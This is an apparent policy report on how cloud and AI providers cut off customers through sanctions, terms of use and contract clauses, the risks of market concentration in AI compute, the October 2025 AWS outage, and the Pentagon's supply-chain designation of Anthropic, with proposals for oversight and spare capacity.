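Israel's defence ministry buys software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation from Microsoft. AP and the Guardian both reported on the ministry's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the war in Gaza (AP, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). After complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and reading internal documents. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the ministry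 had used the technology to harm people or had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft conceded that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August the Guardian reported more specifically that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use, and on 15 August the company announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services.

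Smith wrote that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's files. The reviewers used the company's own financial statements, internal documents, staff messages and other records, which contained information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. But a storage bill doesn't show that the stored files are phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

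Both reviews relied partly on internal documents but reached different results, most likely because by August the reviewers knew which unit and what kind of data to look for. A provider that doesn't read its customers' content can check a specific accusation against its records, but it probably won't discover misuse without journalists, employees or leaks. It is therefore unlikely to cut off a customer that nobody is investigating.

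Microsoft disabled selected subscriptions without closing the ministry's whole account, and its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. A protest group, No Azure for Apartheid, complained that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services for one unit and left most of its contract with the military intact, according to an article from The Verge that TechYes reproduces. This is also evidence that a cloud provider can act quite precisely, though only if the customer keeps the forbidden activity and its other work in separate subscriptions. Smith did not identify the disabled subscriptions, so outsiders can't check whether Microsoft chose the right ones.

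### Cutting off a customer because of who it is

The other two Microsoft cases followed from sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular people or organisations, so it didn't matter what the customer was doing with the services. A provider can apply sanctions if it knows who its customers are and who owns them.

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's oil refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara on 28 July, according to Rediff (2025). Staff lost Outlook email and Teams meetings, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara also complained that it could not access its own data or use products whose licences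 it had fully paid for (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)). All services returned at 10 a.m. on 30 July (Rediff, 2025).

The EU wanted to put pressure on Russia and its energy sector. Cutting off a refinery's email does that only indirectly, and other companies' reactions probably did more. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara had to scale back its refinery because it lacked storage for its fuel and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. Microsoft's suspension mainly hurt office staff and the people who needed to reach them.

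The last Microsoft case concerns one person's email account. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, a few months after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, AP, 15 May 2025) reported that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address.

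Microsoft disputes part of this. In June Smith told journalists that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). His statement is consistent with the staff's account, because the court could keep its services while one official lost his. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft did suspend Khan's account, in consultation with the court, and has since changed its policy. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays another version, in which Microsoft argued that the court itself had moved his email to another provider.

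Khan lost his account because of the sanctions, but it is unclear whether Microsoft or the court disabled it. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that ending the service was the court's decision (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When one MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions and that Khan lost his account as a result, Milward answered "We did", then added that the court can switch its own users on and off. Either could have disabled the account, since both a provider and a customer's own administrators can usually do so.

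Disabling one account and leaving the rest of the organisation connected is about as precise as a provider can be. It still affected Khan's colleagues, who could no longer reach him at his usual address. The restriction was also unrelated to misuse of email.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose between several companies' AI models to help them write code. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would end its contract to supply Cursor. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, and would provide no new models in the meantime.

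OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rules. Its contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a new owner took over. OpenAI therefore had to predict whether SpaceX would comply before it could see how SpaceX would use the models.

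OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withdraw. It sells a rival coding tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the decision as using model access as "a competitive instrument". Musk had also sued OpenAI and lost in May. OpenAI's stated concern may still have been genuine, since it was about to release Astra, a model with critical hacking abilities, and wrote that it had a greater responsibility to make sure customers followed its terms. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as tbreak quotes him, but any company that builds on a rival's model risks being cut off.

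Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build". *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that programmers can now use the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, in Grok Build.

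The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but the companies have not published details. The mention of outputs suggests that OpenAI was worried about SpaceX distilling its models into Grok. Clubic also relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI may want more revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI.

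Because OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, it could reverse its decision to withdraw existing models before Cursor's users lost access to them. Only its refusal to supply new models took effect, which delayed Astra's arrival in Cursor by about three months.

### Where the customers went

The time between the event that prompted a cut-off and the cut-off itself varied a great deal.

| Customer | What prompted the decision | Time until the cut-off | Where the customer or its data went |
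|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 | The Guardian's article, 6 August 2025 | 50 days | Out of the Netherlands, reportedly bound for Amazon's cloud |
| Nayara Energy | EU sanctions, 18 July 2025 | 10 days | To an Indian email provider, then back to Microsoft |
| Karim Khan | US sanctions, 6 February 2025 | At most 98 days | To a Swiss email provider |
| Cursor | SpaceX's purchase, 14 August 2026 | 90 days planned, never carried out | Stayed with OpenAI |

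Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to Guardian reporting in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions. If the sources were right, Microsoft disabled storage that the unit had already emptied, and the surveillance could continue with another provider.

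Even a very large archive can move quickly. Over a connection that carries 100 gigabits per second, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}}{10^{11} \text{ bits per second}} = 80{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 22 \text{ hours}$$

A six-week review doesn't stop a customer from moving data of this kind. Microsoft could have frozen the storage on 6 August and investigated afterwards, but then it would have locked a customer's data because of a newspaper article it had not yet checked.

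The freeze harmed Nayara by cutting it off from the messages and files in its Microsoft accounts, which it could not replace. It quickly replaced the email service itself with one from Rediff, an Indian company whose news site reported the dates. Sudden suspension keeps customers from moving their data, including customers who are wrongly suspended. A provider could reduce the damage by letting the customer read and copy its files while blocking new work, though this would not help when the stored data is the problem, as it was with Unit 8200.

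Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The US order barred American companies from serving him, so a foreign provider was the obvious alternative. He had a harder time with money, because banks in Britain, his home country, blocked his accounts. A cut-off is much more effective when every alternative provider follows the same sanctions or fears them too much to take the customer.

If OpenAI had gone ahead, many of Cursor's users would have had little reason to leave. Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at only about 5%, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Users of Claude and other models could have carried on as before. Programmers who wanted OpenAI's models could have installed its Codex extension in Cursor or entered their own OpenAI API key, paying OpenAI separately. A key would have worked for chat and agents, but not for automatic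 code completion or cloud agents. OpenAI would therefore have kept some of these programmers as direct customers, without SpaceX as an intermediary.

Some customers prepare for a cut-off. Milward told the MPs about Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run certain kinds of work while disconnected for a period. It would protect a hospital from a mistaken suspension, but it would also give extra time to a customer who is misusing the service. Microsoft says it usually can't see what customers do on their own servers.

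### Laws, contracts and the right to object

Khan's case was the only one in which a law clearly forbade an American company to provide the service. Microsoft chose to act against Unit 8200 under its own terms of use, and OpenAI chose to use the change-of-control clause in its contract.

Nayara's case is harder to classify. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions and argued that neither Indian nor US law justified the suspension (WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension*, 2025). Microsoft restored the services within days, while the sanctions were still in force, and said it was discussing the matter with the EU (The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*). This suggests the sanctions did not clearly require a full suspension. Providers have a reason to interpret sanctions broadly,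 because they can face heavy penalties for serving a forbidden customer, while a customer refused by mistake often can't do much about it.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction, a temporary order to restore service, and claimed that Microsoft had broken their contract. The court notified Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored everything two days later, before the hearing. Yadav (2025), in *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*, quotes the judge as seeing no reason to keep the case open now that the services were back. Nayara withdrew its petition, and the court let it return if the problem recurred. The court never ruled on whether Microsoft may apply European sanctions to an Indian customer, so Nayara overstated the outcome when it announced that the court had decided the case in its favour.

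Two days is very fast, even without a ruling. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could take five days just to answer a company's request to reconsider an order. The lawsuit probably helped, though Microsoft has not said why it changed course. Nayara is a big company with lawyers, a contract, and a Microsoft subsidiary in India that it could sue at home, while a small firm might have needed those two days to look for a lawyer.

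Khan was in a weaker position because Microsoft's customer was the court, and he was only one of the court's users. Microsoft says the court made the decision, and the court's staff say Microsoft did, so it isn't clear whom he should have asked to reverse it. Neither Microsoft nor the court could have lifted the US sanctions. Milward promised the MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts, and mentioned commitments in its contracts to support them. That would help a ministry facing a general suspension, but it might not help an individual official whom the US government has named.

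Smith wrote that Microsoft had reviewed its decision with the Israeli ministry, but he mentioned no independent body to which the ministry could appeal. The ministry could presumably have sued, but it would have risked having to discuss a secret surveillance programme in court. SpaceX could negotiate instead, because it had three months and owned a product that OpenAI wanted to be in, though the programmers who used Cursor had no part in those talks.

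Contracts also leave out people who are neither customers nor users. The civilians whose calls Unit 8200 allegedly recorded had no agreement with Microsoft, so they could not enforce the terms meant to protect them. Microsoft investigated because people with inside knowledge talked to a newspaper.

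## What concentration does to the control and to the cost of mistakes

Karim Khan could move his email to a Swiss company because there were plenty of other email providers. A company that loses access to tens of thousands of AI chips has far fewer alternatives, because a few firms own most AI chips. This concentration makes it easier for a government to bind the providers, but it also means that a mistaken restriction can affect a much larger share of AI use.

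### Who owns the chips and who sells cloud services

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, it converts each one into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed ("H100-equivalents"). Google owns the largest share, about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of that share comes from chips Google designs itself.

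In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group, cited in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 61%, compared with 63% a year earlier in Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each.

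Epoch AI measures who owns chips, while Synergy measures who earns cloud revenue. Meta has no cloud division, so its chips count towards the 71% but it has no share of the cloud market. Google uses many of its chips for its own models, search engine and advertising. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again, so it earns cloud revenue from chips it doesn't own. Synergy also includes ordinary storage, databases and web hosting, and estimates that AI services make up only about a third of the market.

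This explains how the big companies' share of chips could rise while the three largest clouds' share of sales fell a little. For a rule about renting chips to AI developers, coverage would be the share of all rented AI compute that comes from the providers the rule binds. Neither figure measures that, and the 71% is a poor guide to it because it includes a lot of compute that nobody rents.

### Labs that run on their own machines

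The know-your-customer proposals work only if a developer rents its chips from another company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how often the leading labs do this.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
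| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents in the table, or 52%. Roughly half of the leading labs' compute therefore has no outside provider to check how they use it. This estimate is rough because the ranges are wide and Meta also rents some chips from Google and CoreWeave.

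A training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, which is 2% of what Google DeepMind uses. Google could do such a run without placing an unusual order with anyone, and under a customer-identification rule it would be both the provider doing the check and the customer being checked.

A government can put the obligation on the developer instead, as the 2023 executive order did, but it then has no second source if the developer runs its own data centres. If OpenAI understated the size of a training run, the government could find the discrepancy in Microsoft's or Oracle's billing records. Only Google would have records of a run in its own data centres, so the government would need inspectors with access to them.

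More labs may soon own their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in buying their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. SpaceX, by contrast, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

The provider that checks a customer may also be its competitor. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and sells its own Gemini models against Claude. A law that required Google to find out what Anthropic was training and when would give Google valuable commercial information. The law would have to require Google to report this information to the government and keep it from its own AI staff, but it would be hard for outsiders to verify that the staff hadn't seen it.

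### What is easier with a few large providers

A regulator that oversees five or ten companies can visit their data centres, agree on a format for reports and telephone someone with the authority to act. By contrast, the identity checks BIS proposed in 2024 might have covered more than 1,800 companies, many of them small firms without lawyers or security staff.

Concentration also makes it harder for a large customer to go unnoticed, because few companies can supply 32,500 chips at once. Those companies also have little capacity to spare. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were using new capacity almost as fast as it arrived (IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026)). At that rate, Amazon adds 32,500 chips in a little over five days. But if other customers have already reserved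 them, a developer that another provider has turned away must wait or pay more.

A developer turned away by the largest clouds can still try a smaller one. Synergy lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest-growing providers. Even a provider with 2% of the $167.7 billion quarterly market would take in about $3.4 billion a quarter, roughly 24 times the estimated $140 million cost of a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. A rule that applied only to the largest clouds would therefore leave a serious gap. It would be better to bind every provider that can supply a cluster of a certain size, whatever its market share. The November rule on data centres abroad works more like this, because small operators also need American chips.

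### What a government cannot threaten

An obligation is only as strong as the penalty for ignoring it. If a government shuts down a small cloud company for refusing to check its customers, those customers will switch to another provider. It can hardly shut down Amazon Web Services, which earned about $46 billion in the third quarter, or $500 million a day. AWS's customers would lose far more than they pay it, because many of them couldn't run their businesses without it. AWS can therefore safely assume that no government will close it over poor record-keeping.

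Fines are a more believable threat, but they have to be large. The $500,000 penalty that got American banks to report large cash transactions in 1985 is less than AWS now earns in a minute and a half. Personal liability for managers, or a ban on signing new customers, would be more useful because either would pressure the provider without cutting off people who already depend on it.

Regulators also rely on the largest companies for information. OpenAI is the only leading lab that has published its compute capacity over time as electrical power, so Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to more than 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A regulator with legal powers could demand the exact number, but it would still need staff who could check it. In the Fable 5 case, the government acted on a warning from Amazon, which was Anthropic's investor, supplier and reseller.

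### Two providers or ten

Suppose two providers each handle half of all AI use, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of being wrongly shut down because of a bad order or a badly executed one. On average, wrongful shutdowns will affect 2% of use per year. If ten equal providers split the market and each has the same 2% risk, the average is still 2%.

The difference is in how the losses are distributed. With two providers, the market loses at least half its capacity if either of them goes down:

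$$1 - 0.98^2 \approx 4\%$$

With ten, at least five have to go down in the same year:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.02^{k}\, 0.98^{10-k} \approx 0.0000007$$

This probability is less than one in a million, and the real chance of losing half the market at once is even smaller, because the five shutdowns would also have to overlap.

| In one year | Two providers | Ten providers |
|---|---|---|
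| Average share of use affected | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one wrongful shutdown | 4% | 18% |
| Chance of losing at least half the market | 4% | Less than one in a million |
| Chance of losing at least half if one order covers everyone | 2% | 2% |

Ten equally sized providers have more shutdowns in total than two, but each shutdown is small enough for the other providers to help replace the lost capacity. The remaining nine need only 11% more capacity to take over the work of one that goes down, while with two providers the remaining one has to double its capacity. The average of 2% therefore understates the harm from concentration, since users who can't move to another provider have to stop all their work.

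The real cloud market is somewhere in between. Amazon has 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, so losing half the market would take several independent mistakes in the same year. A single mistake at Amazon would be enough to lose a quarter. On the same assumptions, the chance of losing a quarter is about 2%, compared with less than 0.1% if there were ten equal providers.

The last row of the table assumes instead that the government sends one order to all ten providers, so a wrong order stops the whole market at once. The chance of losing at least half the market then rises from less than one in a million to 2%. Even if only a tenth of each provider's risk comes from such common orders and the rest is independent, the chance is about one in 500.

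Having several sellers of the same model does not protect customers from an order about that model. Customers could get Fable 5 from Anthropic directly or through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, but a single letter from the Commerce Department removed it from all four. Companies that use different models may also depend on the same cloud, chips or safeguard software, which would make their risks less independent than they look.

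By these numbers, a government can't reduce the risk of a huge mistake by spreading obligations over many firms if it gives them all the same instruction at once. It doesn't follow that ten providers are better overall, because more providers also make displacement easier. A restricted user has nine alternatives in a market of ten and only one in a market of two.

### The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025

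A technical failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives some idea of what happens when part of a very large provider stops. It began in northern Virginia, where AWS has its most popular group of data centres, and lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 2:48 a.m. to 5:20 p.m.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns a name into a network address. Three copies of an AWS program kept the addresses up to date, so that the others could continue if one failed. That night, one copy fell far behind. Another applied a newer list of addresses and began deleting old lists. While it did so, the slow copy replaced the new list with an outdated one, and the other copy then deleted that list. DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address, and the software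 couldn't repair the error.

Engineers had restored the addresses by hand by 5:25 a.m., but customers couldn't reliably start new servers until 4:50 p.m. Servers that were already running stayed healthy. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's servers had lost its connection to many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that requests expired before it could finish them, and more requests joined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this.

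Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and Amazon's own shop were among the thousands of sites and apps that failed or worked badly during the AWS outage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Slack and Zoom also had problems. Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). People who called companies that use AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

A government can lift an order in a minute, but the outage shows that restarting a very large system can take much longer than the interruption itself. AWS corrected the original fault in about two and a half hours and needed nearly five times as long to recover from its effects. A government that wrongly suspended a whole cloud region for an hour couldn't assume that customers would have their services back an hour later. A planned shutdown might go better because engineers could stop the systems in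 a sensible sequence, but an emergency order with a 90-minute deadline leaves little time for that.

Failures like some of these would also make a mistaken order harder to challenge. For nearly three hours, customers couldn't open or update support cases because a faulty subsystem treated legitimate users as unauthorized. Some customers outside Virginia couldn't sign in to their AWS accounts. If a mistaken suspension had similar effects, many customers would have no normal way to report it.

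AWS published its account three days after the outage, and outsiders had to rely on it. The account is detailed and includes embarrassing facts, but The Pragmatic Engineer complains that it doesn't explain why the repair took so long. The Register, a technology news site, theorized that too many experienced engineers had left. A regulator with the power to question staff could have asked them about the delay.

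InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage started a debate about using several AWS regions or leaving the public cloud. Using several regions helps against this kind of failure. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data elsewhere could still use them, though the copies were out of date for a while. But a legal order would normally cover the whole company, so a customer would need a second provider to protect against one.

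### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic's suppliers

The US defence department came close to testing that in February 2026. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

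On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), their actions also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military".

Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's compute, are defence contractors. Read literally, the ban required them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If both had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have had to replace most of its roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what SpaceXAI used in total. Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX also have Pentagon contracts, so most of the obvious replacements would have faced the same choice. A dispute about two military uses could therefore have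 cut off all of Claude's users, including hospitals, banks and programmers.

This didn't happen, mainly because the formal designation in early March was narrower, or at least contractors read it that way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the notice to his company covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Under that reading, a contractor had to take Claude out of its Pentagon work but could keep selling chips to Anthropic.

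Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could offer Claude to everyone except the Department of War. Google said it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Amazon helped customers move Pentagon work from Claude to other models on AWS and kept Claude available for everything else. Claude even stayed on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

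The government later accepted much of this in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the judge that contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. It said they could even use Claude as an ordinary tool to write software for a Pentagon system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

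Concentration made the original threat dangerous, but it probably also helped contain it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large legal departments, and the Pentagon would struggle without these companies. A small cloud company that depended on one military contract might have dropped Anthropic immediately to be safe. Contractors that used several models had less to lose. Lockheed Martin, a weapons manufacturer, expected minimal effects because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models.

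The Pentagon also found it difficult to stop using Claude immediately. It banned contractors from using Claude on its projects but required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It is hard to argue that a supplier is an urgent danger while requiring its product until late summer.

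### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the government had relied on two different statutes. The California court ruled on 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement. It held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Hegseth had no statutory authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, so the broad threat to the company's compute was illegal.

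The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued, and on 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions honestly and openly (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News report).

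Contractors must still keep Claude out of covered defence work, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises, but they can use and supply it elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

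The narrow designation is fairly precise because it covers one customer's projects, and that customer is entitled to choose its suppliers. The Washington ruling may still cause trouble for the kinds of control that Anthropic and OpenAI use on their models. According to the National Law Review, the government could now apply the statute to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. One department might then press a model provider to restrict a dangerous capability while another excludes the provider for having restricted it.

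The California court also examined how much control Anthropic had. The restrictions on the Pentagon's version of Claude were only contract terms, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. Once a customer runs a model in a closed environment, the developer may have no more control over it than a chip manufacturer has over a chip.

### Oversight of critical providers

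Governments could reduce the harm a mistake would do without breaking up the large providers, and European financial regulators have already started. On 18 November 2025 the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets published a list of 19 technology companies they consider critical to the financial sector. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

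Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the authorities can demand documents from these companies, inspect their premises and recommend changes. They can impose daily fines on a company for withholding information, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to stop using a provider. That threat isn't very credible either if most of a country's banks depend on the same cloud.

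The inspections are more valuable than the threat. Before the next outage, inspectors could ask AWS whether it has tested a procedure for restarting its server management system, and afterwards they could check its explanation of the outage. A similar scheme for AI could require Google and Meta to disclose the compute their own labs use, which no customer-identification rule would reveal. A government would also learn which hospitals and power companies depend on a provider before ordering that provider to stop anything.

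Oversight by European supervisors can make a cloud company more resilient, but it does little about wrongful orders, because the supervisors can't stop the US Commerce Department from sending the company such an order by letter.

### Spare capacity and public compute

A customer that can move its work within hours loses much less from a shutdown. The difficulty is that somebody has to own and pay for the empty chips. If a provider with a share $s$ of the market stops, the others need this much more capacity to replace it:

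$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

To replace a provider with Amazon's 26% share, the others would have to take on 35% more work, so they would normally have to leave about a quarter of their chips idle. No company will do that voluntarily when customers want every new chip. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping 100,000 H100s in reserve for a year means giving up about $1.75 billion in rent.

The computing power that AI companies use for research is a cheaper reserve that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. Research can usually wait, so providers could agree in advance to pause training during an emergency and use the chips to serve hospitals, banks and other urgent users of a failed competitor. Before any shutdown begins, the providers and these customers would need to arrange compatible software, copies of the customers'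 data and contracts that settle who pays.

Governments can also build their own computers. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s, which is 1.4% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It couldn't replace a large cloud provider or complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days. But running a finished model takes far less computing power, so a public computer could keep an open-weight model available to hospitals and emergency services. It could also let a regulator test a model without asking the provider for chips.

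National compute helps most when the wrongful order comes from another country. A German hospital that can use a public computer in Germany, and has a model to run on it, doesn't depend on a decision in Washington. If the German government makes the mistake, the public computer's operator may be the first to comply, so the computer would be a poor safeguard unless an independent body decided who could use it.

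### Orders to one provider or to all

The two-versus-ten calculation suggests that an order to the whole market should be much harder to issue than an order to one company. For example, a government could require a second official's approval and make the order expire after a few days. A court could examine the evidence before any renewal, so the people who lose access would get a review while it could still help them.

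The order's content matters just as much. If exploit building accounts for 5% of AI use, a mistaken order to all ten providers to stop only exploit building removes 5% of the market's use, while a mistaken order to stop all AI services removes all of it. The narrower order is just as likely to be wrong, but it does a twentieth of the damage.

A government could also send an order to one provider first and see what goes wrong before extending it to the rest. This would work well for a new safeguard or a restriction on a broad capability, but badly for stopping a particular criminal group, which would move to another provider during the trial. In that case it makes sense to notify all providers at once, since a mistake would cut off only one customer, who should be able to appeal once instead of separately to ten companies.
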